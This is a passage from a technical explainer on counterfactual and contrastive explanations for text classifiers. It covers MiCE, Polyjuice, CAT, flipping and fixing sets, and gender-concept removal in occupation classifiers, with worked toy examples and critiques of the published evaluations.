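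inc(f, x) = max(0, d(f(f(x)), f(x)) − d(f(x), x))

Here d counts the words that one must insert, delete or replace.

Suppose an editor changes "bland" to "fine" in the restaurant review, which makes it positive. The editor then changes two words to make the review negative again. Restoring "bland" would have taken only one change, so the inconsistency is 1.

An inconsistency of zero does not prove that the first edit was minimal. Suppose the editor changes "bland" to "fine" and "warm" to "superb", then gets back to "negative" by changing "superb" to "slow". The second edit is shorter than the first, so the inconsistency is zero, even though half of the first edit was unnecessary. A positive value shows only that the second edit was too long, and someone who wants an explanation of the original decision sees just the first.

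Filandrianos and colleagues ran this test on 500 IMDb reviews and on newsgroup posts. They tested MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler, which makes adversarial examples by replacing influential words with synonyms. The table gives the average inconsistency of the first return trip, and the IMDb flip rates after one edit and after nine successive edits.

| Editor | Extra words, IMDb | Extra words, newsgroups | Flip rate, first edit | Flip rate, after nine edits |
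|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 0.86 | 11.11 | 100% | 85.6% |
| Polyjuice | 6.21 | 0.99 | 87.5% | 96.8% |
| TextFooler | 0.01 | 0.04 | 62.0% | 78.7% |

TextFooler is the most consistent of the three, though it fails on more than a third of the reviews. Consistency is evidently not enough to make an edit a good explanation, because swapping words for synonyms gives a reader little idea of why the label changed.

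Polyjuice's result on IMDb is due to heavy deletion. In 83% of its first two rounds of edits, it deleted more than 70% of the text, and the average length of the reviews fell from 204 tokens to 29. Deleting most of a review may well change its label, but it hardly narrows down which parts of the text mattered.

On IMDb, MiCE's edits back to the original label were only slightly too long. But when Filandrianos and colleagues had MiCE flip the texts away from that label a second time, the edits were about 11 words longer than the edits back. The researchers suggest that MiCE leaves remnants of the original opinion in the text, which make the original label easy to restore and hard to flip again. In one of their examples, the edited review still contains several phrases of praise.

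The newsgroup figure of 11.11 is less convincing because there are many topics and MiCE has to target one of them as the foil. If the return edit targets a topic other than the original one, the original post is no longer a correct answer, so a longer edit doesn't prove that MiCE failed to find a shorter one. The same is true of reviews whose label didn't flip after the first edit.

Polyjuice's flip rates also show that studies are hard to compare. It flipped 87.5% of the reviews here, but only 35% of the short film reviews in the comparison by McAleese and Keane. The reviews and classifiers differed, and Filandrianos and colleagues picked the best edit from a pool. *CEval* (2024), a benchmark for such editors, was made to address this problem. Its survey of earlier work lists different datasets, measures and rival methods for almost every study, and MiCE's original tests compared it only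 with variants of itself.

### From a flipped label to a reason

Suppose that an editor changes "bland" to "fine", the label flips, and the owner concludes that the classifier returned "negative" because the food was bland. Depending on how much the owner means by this, the conclusion relies on some or all of the following premises:

1. The classifier gives the edited review the foil label.
2. Every part of the edit was necessary for the flip.
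3. The edit worked by removing what was there, and not by adding something new.
4. No other small edit would have flipped the label.
5. Anything that supported the original label would have flipped it if changed on its own.

The flip test shows only that the label changed. For the edit from "bland" to "fine", the next two premises also hold, because the edit changes only one word and "fine" has a weight of 0. The owner can therefore say that the label depended on "bland", given the rest of the review. The owner would need the fourth premise to call "bland" the only reason, and the fifth to say that nothing else contributed.

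Changing "warm" to "superb" also flips this review's label, so the claim that no other small edit would flip it is false here. Someone who sees only one of the edits will speak to the cook if it changes "bland" and to the waiters if it changes "warm".

The two edits also work differently. Changing "warm" to the neutral "fine" would lower the score from −0.5 to −2, so "warm" was raising the score. Changing "warm" to "superb" flips the label only because "superb" is stronger praise. That edit is a fair explanation of why the review wasn't labeled positive, since stronger praise for the service would have been enough, but it would be wrong to conclude that "warm" made the review negative.

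The fifth premise fails when a decision has more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call overdetermination. The review "The food was bland and the service was slow" scores −3.5. If "bland" becomes "fine", the score is −1.5, and if "slow" becomes "fine", it is −2. The label stays "negative" both times because each word is enough to keep the review negative without the other. Someone who neutralises one word at a time will therefore wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The score reaches 0 and the label flips only when both words become neutral.

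An editor that can add praise can flip the label with one change, because replacing "bland" with "superb" raises the score to +1.5. But the edit again identifies only one of two equally good complaints, so the reader won't learn about the other. Long reviews often contain several complaints, which may be one reason MiCE had to change so many words on IMDb.

### Sets that flip and sets that fix

Two definitions from formal logic help separate these cases. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives them for image classifiers, but they apply to any list of features, including the words of a text.

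- A **flipping set** is a set of features that someone can change to get a different label while leaving everything else as it is. The formal name is contrastive explanation.
- A **fixing set** is a set of features that guarantees the label as long as they stay the same, whatever happens to everything else. The formal name is abductive explanation.

Both kinds have to be minimal in the same sense as MiCE's edits ideally would be: no smaller set inside them would do.

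The sets depend on which changes count. The table shows the sets for the two restaurant reviews, assuming that only the words describing the food and the service can change. In the first and third rows, a word can only become the neutral "fine". In the other rows, it can become any of the classifier's five words.

| Review | Allowed replacements | Flipping sets | Fixing sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| bland, warm | only "fine" | {bland} | {bland} |
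| bland, warm | all five words | {bland}, {warm} | {bland, warm} |
| bland, slow | only "fine" | {bland, slow} | {bland}, {slow} |
| bland, slow | all five words | {bland}, {slow} | {bland, slow} |

The third row shows two sufficient causes. Each word is a fixing set by itself, but the only flipping set contains both.

In every row, each fixing set shares at least one word with each flipping set. Otherwise, someone could flip the label by changing the flipping set while leaving the fixing set intact, but an intact fixing set guarantees that the label won't change. The fixing sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a word with every flipping set, and vice versa, so anyone who has a complete list of one kind can work out the other.

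If a valid edit only replaces words, the replaced words contain a flipping set, so every fixing set must include at least one of them. MiCE's change from 7/10 to 4/10 shows that no part of that film review could guarantee the label "positive" without the rating. It doesn't show that the rating alone guaranteed the label, which would mean the classifier ignored the rest of the review. To test that, one would have to keep the rating and change everything else.

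### Finding the sets

Canizales and colleagues adapt an algorithm that looks for flipping sets and fixing sets at the same time. In each round, it picks a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every flipping set found so far and doesn't contain a known fixing set. It then checks whether keeping these features guarantees the label. If so, it removes any unnecessary features and records the result as a fixing set. If not, the features it didn't pick must contain a flipping set, and it narrows them down to one.

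The review "The food was bland, the waiter was slow, the bill was slow and the view was superb" scores −2, and "fine" is the only replacement allowed.

1. The algorithm starts by keeping nothing. The label can flip, and shrinking the list of changeable words gives the flipping set {slow waiter, slow bill}.
2. It keeps "slow" for the waiter, which meets that set. The label can still flip, because making "bland" neutral brings the score to 0. This gives the flipping set {bland}.
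3. It keeps "bland" and the slow waiter. Now the score can't rise above −0.5, so this is a fixing set.
4. It keeps "bland" and the slow bill, which is a fixing set for the same reason.

No other candidate remains, so the search ends after four checks.

For a real classifier, each of these checks can require an enormous number of model runs. Confirming that ten words fix the label of a 230-word review would mean testing every combination of the other 220 words, which is more than 10^66 texts even if each word could only stay or become neutral. Canizales and colleagues instead erase all the other features at once and run the model once, which is enough if restoring a feature never moves the model away from its original label.

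They report evidence for this assumption in their image classifiers, but the assumption fails for the review above. If everything except "bland" becomes neutral, the score is −2, so the shortcut accepts "bland" as a fixing set. But if "superb" is then restored while both delays stay neutral, the score rises to +1 and the label becomes "positive". Any review that mixes praise and complaint can cause this problem.

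Canizales and colleagues also work with concepts, such as "forest" or "harbour", which they erase from a model's internal representation of an image. They have 150 to 300 features per classifier, but a single image can still have hundreds or thousands of explanations, so they limit the search. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, likewise name the large number of features as the main obstacle, especially for deep neural networks. Their algorithms speed up the search with methods for finding adversarial examples.

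### Showing several edits, or measuring effects

One remedy is to show people more than one edit. In the restaurant example, two edits would be enough to show that either the food or the service could have made the difference. When hundreds of edits are possible, someone has to choose which to show because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a long list would overwhelm people. They suggest giving each word an attribution score and adding a few edits that contradict the scores.

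The Polyjuice paper gives an example from a classifier that judges whether two questions have the same meaning. The classifier called two questions about helping a friend with depression duplicates, with 98.2% confidence. The attribution method SHAP gave "friend" a low importance score, but changing it to "woman" in one of the questions flipped the label. Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" did not flip it, although SHAP had given that phrase a high score.

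Wu and colleagues tested the idea with 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanations. The students saw a pair of questions, the classifier's label and the SHAP scores. They wrote roughly six edits of their own and learned how the classifier labelled them. Then they predicted its labels for six new edits. On the surprising edits that Polyjuice supplied, they were wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing.

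The edits evidently contained information that the students didn't have, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether seeing them would have improved later predictions. They might not have helped, because edits chosen for being surprising show where the classifier departs from its attribution scores, and may give a poor picture of how it usually behaves.

Another remedy is to measure how far the classifier's output moves, whether or not the label flips. In the review with bland food and slow service, neutralising "bland" raises the score by 2 and neutralising "slow" raises it by 1.5. The explanation now includes both complaints and lists the one with the larger effect first. The same measure works for whole concepts, such as a complaint about the service.

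This requires access to the classifier's scores, which not everyone has. The effects are also harder to interpret when they don't add up. Suppose the restaurant classifier used the standard logistic function to turn its score into a probability. The probability of "negative" would be 97% for the original review, 82% without "bland", 88% without "slow" and 50% without either. Removing the words separately lowers the probability by 15 and 9 points, but removing both lowers it by 47. The owner also can't tell from the 15 points for "bland" what would have been enough to make the review positive, which was the original question.

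Counting flips over many texts avoids the need for scores. Wu and colleagues took 895 premise-hypothesis pairs that a classifier had correctly labelled "neutral" and used Polyjuice to negate the hypotheses. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the label to "contradiction" in about 43% of cases, while replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so in 92.8%. This is good evidence that the classifier generally treats "no" as a sign of contradiction, but explaining why a particular pair got its label still requires examining that pair.

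## CAT: naming the attributes that an edit adds or removes

An edit that flips the label shows which words changed, but the reader still has to work out what kind of change mattered. In *Let the CAT out of the bag*, Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2022) give the example of the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says", which a news classifier labelled "sci-tech". Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changes the label to "business", and so does replacing "time" with "investment". The researchers find the second edit less informative, because the headline already mentioned money and is still about technologies.

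Their method, Contrastive Attributed explanations for Text (CAT), uses topics to choose between such edits. It also shows the reader these topics as a list of attributes that the edit added or removed, such as politics or medicine. The researchers hope this list will help people find bias. For example, if one edit removes a pronoun and another replaces a gendered noun, a reader may not see what the two edits have in common unless the list names the same attribute, such as motherhood, for both.

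### From a headline to a list of topics

The 42 attributes come from separate classifiers, which Chemmengath and colleagues trained on other texts. Twenty-two attributes, including politics, money and travel, come from HuffPost headlines, and each has its own yes-or-no classifier. The other 20 are newsgroup topics, such as cryptography, hockey and space, and a single classifier assigns them probabilities that sum to 1.

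One headline in the paper reads "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders", and the explained model labelled it "sci-tech". CAT works as follows:

1. A feature attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients, ranks the words by their importance for the label. (Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients, but a method that needs only its outputs could take its place.)
2. The program hides an important word, here "file", and BERT suggests replacements. It also tries inserting a new word on either side of an important one.
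3. The explained model labels each candidate, and the attribute classifiers score it.
4. The program keeps the candidates that do best on a combined score. If it needs to change more words, it repeats the process on those.

CAT's edited headline was "Movie Studios to sue illegal film tax traders", which the classifier labelled "business". CAT listed entertainment and politics as added topics and cryptography as a removed one. According to the CAT paper, "tax" could belong to either added topic, while the removed word "file" suggests software files, which are often encrypted. MiCE's edit of the same headline ended in "illegal film - Investors", and MiCE listed no topics.

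Unlike MiCE's editor, BERT has not been trained to write text for a given label. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* that suggestions from such a model often need filtering. CAT filters them using the combined score.

CAT counts an attribute as added if its score rises by more than a threshold τ, and as removed if its score falls by more than τ. The threshold is 0.3 for the HuffPost attributes but 0.05 for the 20 newsgroup topics, whose scores add up to 1 and therefore average 0.05. Because the total is fixed, one topic's score can rise only if others fall, so CAT may report that an edit removed cryptography from a text that was never about cryptography.

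### The combined score

For an original text x with label y, CAT looks for the edited text x′ that maximises

A(x′) − βN(x′) + λC(x′) + ηp(x′) − νd(x′, x)

| Term | Meaning | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | largest rise or fall in any attribute's score | favours edits that clearly change a topic | 1 |
| N | number of attributes that change by more than τ | keeps the list of topics short | β = 3 |
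| C | explained model's highest score for any label except y, minus its score for y on the original text | favours edits that flip the label | λ = 5 |
| p | how well the new words fit, according to BERT | favours fluent text | η = 1 |
| d | number of words inserted, deleted or replaced | keeps the edit small | ν = 2 |

The attribute terms don't seem to have the effect that the researchers wanted. Suppose "jobs" raises one attribute's score by 0.6, "investment" changes no score by more than 0.2, and the two edits are otherwise equally good. The attribute terms give "jobs" 0.6 − 3 = −2.4 points and "investment" 0.2, so the program would choose "investment", the edit that the researchers considered less informative. If attribute scores lie between 0 and 1, as the thresholds suggest, an attribute that changes enough to be listed always lowers the edit's total.

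Yet the published examples list up to seven topics for one edit, which would subtract 21 points from its score. Perhaps every other edit scored worse, or the program weighs the terms differently from the published formula. BERT's contribution may also have been decisive, because the researchers used its raw scores, which have no upper limit.

They chose the weights by judging explanations for 50 texts by eye. This is understandable, since nobody has a list of correct explanations to compare them with, but it favours lists of topics that look convincing.

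### Smaller edits than MiCE

Chemmengath and colleagues tested CAT on 500 texts from each of four collections: AG News headlines, Yelp reviews (positive or negative), DBpedia descriptions (14 kinds of thing, such as villages and companies) and SNLI sentence pairs. The table compares CAT with MiCE on classifiers built on RoBERTa. As in MiCE's own tests, the ideal fluency is 1.

| Collection | Flip rate, MiCE | Flip rate, CAT | Words changed, MiCE | Words changed, CAT | Fluency, MiCE | Fluency, CAT |
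|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100% | 100% | 42% | 19% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Yelp | 99% | 100% | 35% | 11% | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| DBpedia | 81% | 100% | 28% | 9% | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| SNLI | 100% | 100% | 25% | 7% | 1.14 | 1.03 |

They also compared CAT with Generate Your Counterfactuals (GYC), which steers the language model GPT-2 by altering its internal representation of the text. On a simpler kind of classifier, GYC flipped the decision on 42% of the AG News headlines, 70% of the Yelp reviews and 72% of the DBpedia descriptions, and changed between 40% and 52% of the words. CAT flipped the decision on all of them and changed between 16% and 23% of the words.

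CAT had an easier task on three of the collections. MiCE and GYC aim for a particular foil, while CAT accepts any label except the original, and DBpedia has 13 others. This also makes CAT less useful to someone who asks why a headline was not labelled "business", because its edit may change the label to "sports" instead. The methods had the same task on Yelp, which has only two labels, and CAT still changed 11% of the words there, compared with 35% for MiCE. This is good evidence that CAT finds small edits. CAT took about twice as long as MiCE, not counting the time to train MiCE's editor.

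None of these measures involves the list of topics. An edit would get the same scores if the list were wrong or missing.

### What the attributes did for readers

The evidence for the attributes comes from two user studies with a total of 75 volunteers with backgrounds in data science, engineering and business analytics. In one, 37 people compared CAT with GYC. In the other, 38 compared it with MiCE, with and without MiCE's usual training. Both studies also included a version of CAT without attributes.

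The participants saw an AG News headline, an edited version and the label of the edited version. They then guessed the label of the original, choosing one of the four news categories or "can't tell". One headline was about a movement to register younger voters. The edited version had "players" instead of "voters", its label was "sports", and CAT named hockey as an attribute.

People guessed the label clearly better with CAT than with GYC, and better than with MiCE by a smaller margin. But people can often guess the label from the headline alone, and no group did the task without an explanation, so it is unclear how much any of the explanations helped.

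Chemmengath and colleagues say the results show the benefit of the attributes. The guesses don't support this, because the version of CAT without attributes also clearly beat GYC, and the researchers report no gain in accuracy from adding attributes.

On five-point scales, participants rated CAT's explanations with attributes as more complete, sufficient, satisfactory and understandable than those of the other methods, including CAT without attributes. One participant was puzzled by the questions and asked, "What is complete, sufficient and understandable explanation in a word change?" The ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but nobody had checked whether the topics were the reason for the classifier's decision, and the participants had no way to find out.

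### Did the topic cause the flip?

CAT's edits pass the flip test, but no such test supports its list of topics. The attribute classifiers only compare the two texts and have no information about how the explained model works. They can misclassify a text, or correctly identify a topic that had nothing to do with the flip.

Some of the lists are obviously irrelevant. When CAT changed a Yelp review from positive to negative by inserting "never" into "i definitely will go back", the only attribute change it listed was the removal of entertainment. When it made another review positive by replacing "rude" with "perfect", it listed cryptography as added and entertainment, medicine and space as removed. Chemmengath and colleagues acknowledge that attributes from news sources often don't help explain sentiment, and that good explanations require good attributes. CAT can only use its 42 attributes,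 whereas some later methods have a language model propose the concepts.

A sensible-looking list can mislead more easily. In one SNLI item, the premise has two outdoor workers talking "while on break", and the hypothesis is "people on sidewalk". Changing "break" to "lawn" changed the label from "entailment" to "contradiction". CAT reported that the edit removed electronics, and the researchers think this helps explain why the new label was not "neutral". A much simpler explanation is that people on a lawn are not on a sidewalk.

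The researchers also conclude from two headlines that the classifier associates business with politics, but if the topics mattered at all, the headlines suggest the opposite. Replacing "factory" with "population" in "Pace of U.S. Factory Growth Climbs in Dec" added politics, removed money, and changed the label from "business" to "sci-tech". Replacing "corruption" with "funds" in a headline about corruption in Nigeria's banks added money, removed politics, and changed the label from "world" to "business". Both headlines were therefore labelled "business" in the version with more money and less politics.

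### When a rewrite changes something else

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how easily the effect of another change can be mistaken for the effect of an attribute. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. In one experiment, they put typing errors into film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant and change nothing else.

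When GPT-4o rewrote one review so that it no longer began with a vowel, the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors. When it rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the errors did not come back and the score stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had made no difference.

Reber and colleagues therefore compare the first rewrite with the second, not with the original, and average the differences over many texts. They prove that this gives the correct average effect if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the score independently of the attribute. The comparison cancels out changes made in both rewrites, such as corrected errors, but not a change that comes only with the attribute. The average also doesn't explain individual decisions. *VoirDire* (2026), which concerns language models that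 judge texts, accounts for the same problem with an error term for rewrites that pass their checks but change more than the intended attribute.

### Several wordings of the same change

One can test whether the topic mattered by making the same change of topic in several wordings and running each version through the model being explained. With the restaurant classifier, changing "bland" to "fine" removed both the word and the complaint, so that one edit could not show which of them mattered.

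For the film headline, CAT's list suggests that the label became "business" because the headline was no longer about computer files. The label may instead have changed because "traders" sounds like people in finance once "file" is gone. The following illustrative edits would help to distinguish between these explanations.

| End of the edited headline | About computer files? | Contains "traders"? | Label if the topic decides | Label if "traders" without "file" decides |
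|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal poster traders | no | yes | business | business |
| illegal costume sellers | no | no | business | not business |
| illegal film download traders | yes | yes | sci-tech | business |
| illegal film download sellers | yes | no | sci-tech | not business |

Each row needs several headlines, since a single wording can flip the label for reasons unrelated to the topic. People should also confirm that the topic changed, because the check is partly a test of the attribute classifiers. If 18 of 20 edits that remove the topic flip the label and only 2 of 20 that keep it do, the topic probably matters. If 17 of the 20 that keep it also flip the label, the original headline was probably so close to the decision boundary that almost any edit would have flipped it.

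Chemmengath and colleagues did not do this. They present one edit for each text and don't report how accurate the attribute classifiers are. They warn that a dishonest developer could mislead people by supplying misnamed attribute classifiers, but an honest developer can also mislead people unintentionally.

CAT could run a rough version of the check with almost no extra computation, because it already has the explained model's scores and the attribute scores for every candidate it considers. It could report how often the label flipped among the candidates that removed cryptography, and how often among those that didn't. The check would be rough because BERT's suggestions for one headline cover a narrow range of wordings, and many will be near-synonyms. Still, if the two rates were about the same, that would be a good reason to leave cryptography off the list.

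## Occupations and gender in short biographies: changing the representation and not the text

CAT took its topics from classifiers unconnected to the explained model. Another approach is to change the concept inside the explained model. The model's internal representation of a text often encodes properties such as the gender of the person described, and one can alter the part that encodes gender to see how the decision changes while the text stays the same.

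*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) does this with two classifiers. One predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and the other predicts people's occupations from short biographies.

### Why only one direction separates two labels

The list of numbers that reaches the last layer of a classifier is the text's representation, h. For each label i, the last layer has a list of weights w_i, as long as h, and usually a constant b_i. The label's score is w_i·h + b_i, where w_i·h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The classifier turns the scores into probabilities:

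p_i = exp(w_i·h + b_i) / Σ_k exp(w_k·h + b_k)

The denominator is the same for every label, so it cancels out when one divides the fact's probability by the foil's. Taking the logarithm gives

log(p_fact / p_foil) = (w_fact − w_foil)·h + b_fact − b_foil

The constants are the same for all texts, so the balance between fact and foil depends on the text only through u·h, where u = w_fact − w_foil. Moving h along the direction u shifts this balance, while moving it at right angles to u doesn't affect the balance but may change the probabilities of other labels.

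Projecting h onto u keeps the part that distinguishes fact from foil and discards the rest:

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u

To measure a concept's role, Jacovi and colleagues remove the concept from h and project what is left onto u. They then look at the probability that fact and foil have between them, and compare the fact's share before and after:

δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil)

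Here p denotes the probabilities before the change and q those after it. A δ near 1 means that the change moved the classifier almost entirely from the fact to the foil. The projection can't affect δ, because u·C(h) = u·h. The measure is contrastive because it ignores all labels except the fact and the foil.

### A biography with two numbers

Suppose a representation has only two numbers. The first is high for legal work and low for medical work, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. The weights are (2, 1) for "paralegal", (2, −1) for "attorney" and (−2, −1) for "surgeon", with no constant terms. A woman's biography with h = (1.5, 1) gets the scores 4, 2 and −4, so the classifier labels it "paralegal". Setting the second number to 0 removes gender and leaves (1.5, 0).

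| | Foil: attorney | Foil: surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Direction u | (0, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Projection of h onto u | (0, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| u·h, with gender | 2 | 8 |
| u·h, without gender | 0 | 6 |
| Share for "paralegal", with gender | 88.1% | 99.97% |
| Share for "paralegal", without gender | 50% | 99.75% |
| δ | 0.38 | 0.002 |

Gender explains why the classifier chose "paralegal" and not "attorney", but it hardly explains why it didn't choose "surgeon". Yet removing gender lowered u·h by 2 in both cases. The second δ is tiny only because "surgeon" scored so far below "paralegal". This makes sense if the question is whether gender could have changed the decision, but it means δ tends to be larger for pairs of labels whose scores were already close.

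In a real representation, gender is spread over many numbers. Jacovi and colleagues remove it by iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict gender from h, delete the direction the classifier uses, and repeat until no linear classifier can predict gender from what remains.

### Which concepts mattered in textual inference

The inference classifier is a RoBERTa-large model trained on MultiNLI, a collection of premise-hypothesis pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. It was right 90.1% of the time.

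To check their method, Jacovi and colleagues first put "Indeed," in front of every hypothesis labelled "entailment" and "Though," in front of the others, and trained a classifier on the result. Then they hid the words of a hypothesis one at a time. The added word should have the largest δ when "entailment" is the fact or the foil, and not otherwise. This was true in 98.5% of cases, and in 96% to 97% when they marked one of the other labels. This is good support for the measure, but the check hid words and didn't test the removal of concepts.

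They then examined three concepts that researchers already suspected classifiers of exploiting:

| Concept | Fact | δ against entailment | δ against contradiction | δ against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All content words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise | entailment | – | 0.006 | 0.433 |
| A classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets the label right | entailment | – | −0.005 | −0.031 |
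| The hypothesis contains a negation | contradiction | 0.195 | – | 0.051 |

Word overlap is the clearest case. It helps explain why the classifier chose "entailment" over "neutral", but has almost nothing to do with why it didn't choose "contradiction". An explanation without a foil would not have shown this difference. The hypothesis-only concept had little effect on MultiNLI but a large one on SNLI, where δ was 0.505 against "contradiction" and 0.463 against "neutral".

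Removing negation from the representation gave inconclusive results, so two of the researchers rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand. They meant to add a negation without changing the meaning, but "The street is crowded" became "The street is not empty", which is a weaker claim. Part of the measured effect may come from such differences in meaning.

### Which occupations gender separates

The occupation classifier is also a RoBERTa-large model. It chooses among 27 occupations and was right 87.5% of the time on BIOS, a collection of online biographies. Jacovi and colleagues removed gender from the model's representation of each biography and looked for the pairs of occupations with the largest δ.

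| Fact (share of men in the data) | Foil (share of men) | δ | "Male" counts in favour of |
|---|---|---|---|
| paralegal (9%) | attorney (62%) | 0.804 | attorney |
| professor (55%) | teacher (41%) | 0.225 | professor |
| accountant (63%) | psychologist (37%) | 0.108 | accountant |
| nurse (9%) | physician (47%) | 0.084 | physician |
| teacher (41%) | poet (53%) | 0.072 | poet |

In every pair, being male counts in favour of the occupation with more men. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses gender to tell similar occupations apart. This is probably right, although δ would favour similar occupations anyway.

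They also hid names and pronouns in the text without changing the representation. "Attorney" was again the most affected foil for "paralegal", but δ was only about 0.105, an eighth of the value for removing gender from the representation. For "nurse" against "physician", δ was 0.035 instead of 0.084. Biographies also signal gender in other ways, so we should expect some gap. But a gap this large could also mean that removing gender from the representation removed other information too.

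Hiding words also explains single decisions. The classifier labelled a medical student's biography "physician" when the correct label was "surgeon". The most important phrase was "top medicine" when no foil was given, but "patients died" when the foil was "surgeon". Surgeons also study medicine, so "top medicine" does little to explain why the classifier chose "physician" over "surgeon".

The projection becomes informative when we look at the probabilities of all the labels. In the two-number example, projecting onto the attorney direction leaves (0, 1), which contains no information about law or medicine, and the probability of "surgeon" rises from 0.03% to 11%. Jacovi and colleagues found the same pattern in BIOS. When the classifier had predicted "attorney", keeping only the contrast with "paralegal" changed its probabilities far more than keeping only the contrast with "DJ". The features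 that separate attorneys from paralegals therefore account for only a small part of the "attorney" prediction.

### Swapping a concept's value

Removal shows that gender mattered, but not what the classifier would have said about a man with the same career. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, therefore replace one value of a concept with another. They split the representation into a part x∥ that contains all the linear information about the concept and a part x⊥ at right angles to it. For gender, x∥ has one dimension out of 768. They keep x⊥ and replace x∥ with a prediction,

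x∥ = W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

where z is the new value. They fit W(z) and b(z) by linear regression on texts that really have that value. The new x∥ is thus what one would expect in a text about a man whose biography is otherwise like this one.

In the two-number example, suppose that men's biographies with a first number of 1.5 have an average second number of −0.7. The altered representation is then (1.5, −0.7). It scores 2.3 for "paralegal" and 3.7 for "attorney", so the label flips, whereas removing gender only produced a tie.

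### Comparison with rewritten texts

Lemberger and Saillenfest built EEEC+, a set of 40,000 short artificial texts about people in different moods, to test whether altering a text's representation can replace rewriting the text. These texts are easy to rewrite because a program only has to swap names and pronouns, such as "Heidi" and "her" for "Hugh" and "him". The model being explained is a linear classifier that predicts one of five moods from BERT's representation of the text. In one version of its training data, mood was unrelated to gender or race. In the other, joy was much more common than other moods in texts about women, or about Black Americans.

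The table shows how often the altered representation and the rewritten text got the same mood label. The other columns give average distances between the classifier's probabilities, from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Concept and training data | Same label | Altered to rewritten | Original to rewritten | Original to altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, no connection | 82.7% | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.013 |
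| Gender, connected with mood | 71.8% | 0.237 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, no connection | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race, connected with mood | 73.9% | 0.228 | 0.192 | 0.211 |

Lemberger and Saillenfest consider these results encouraging, but they don't compare them with the predictions for the unaltered originals. On average, the original's prediction was just as close to the rewritten text's prediction as the altered representation's was, and closer when the classifier had learned a bias. The altered representation is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier would treat an individual rewritten text.

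They reply that a small share of bad cases worsens the average. When they ranked the texts by how well the two predictions matched, the estimated and real effects of gender had a correlation above 0.75 in the 66% that matched best. This is weak evidence, because they selected those texts for good matches, and a user without the rewritten texts could not identify them.

Changing the representation detects bias better than rewriting the text. Swapping gender in the representation moved the predictions by 0.280 when the classifier had learned to connect gender with mood and by only 0.013 when it hadn't. Rewriting the texts moved them by 0.225 and 0.159, a much smaller difference, presumably because a new name changes more than the gender.

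The results were similar for restaurant reviews from CEBaB, which people had rewritten to change one aspect of the meal. When the food went from bad to good, the predicted rating rose by an average of 1.83 stars with the rewritten reviews and 2.15 with altered representations. For service, the increases were 1.36 and 2.02. Substituting another real review with the right combination of aspects gave averages closer to those from the rewritten reviews (1.87 for food and 1.46 for service). For individual reviews, altered representations predicted the size of the effect better than these substitutes did, but neither predicted its direction much better than chance.

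Lemberger and Saillenfest searched real biographies for men whose occupation the classifier got right only after the swap. Most often, the classifier had mistaken male interior designers for architects and male paralegals for attorneys. Altering the representations also found eight of the ten worst confusions that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had found by exchanging gendered words in biographies.

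### What else the removal changes

The approach is most useful for concepts that are hard to change in words. For example, removing the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis requires rewriting one of them, which may change the correct label. The approach also needs no editor, so fluency is not a problem. But it requires access to the representation and the last layer, which companies that sell access to a language model often don't provide.

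More seriously, removing a concept can damage other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed grammatical information from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. When they used INLP to remove the grammatical relations between words, accuracy fell from 94% to 9%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 5%, so the drop is not evidence that BERT relied on grammar. Mean projection, which deletes one direction per class, reduced accuracy to 79%, while deleting random directions left it at 94%. Jacovi and colleagues used INLP and don't report a comparison with random directions. The damage may be smaller in their case because gender has only two values in BIOS, but we can't tell from δ.

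A classifier that ignores gender can still appear to use it when the direction removed as "gender" also contains other features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear classifier trained to detect a concept may also rely on features correlated with it, even when it doesn't need them. Suppose an occupation classifier returns "teacher" if the first of two numbers is positive and "professor" otherwise, and only the second number encodes gender. If teachers are more often women, the gender classifier may learn the direction (0.6, 0.8), which combines both numbers. Removing this direction from (0.5, 2) leaves (−0.64, 0.48), so the decision changes from "teacher" to "professor" because the first number is now negative.

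Kumar and colleagues observed this on MultiNLI. They trained a classifier so that it didn't use negation, then removed negation with INLP. Whenever negation and the label were correlated in the data used for the removal, the classifier eventually did no better than guessing. Gender and occupation are strongly correlated in BIOS, especially for paralegals, so part of the 0.804 may reflect lost information about the work. Lemberger and Saillenfest's gentler projection only partly avoids this problem, because the average difference between men's and women's biographies includes differences in their jobs.

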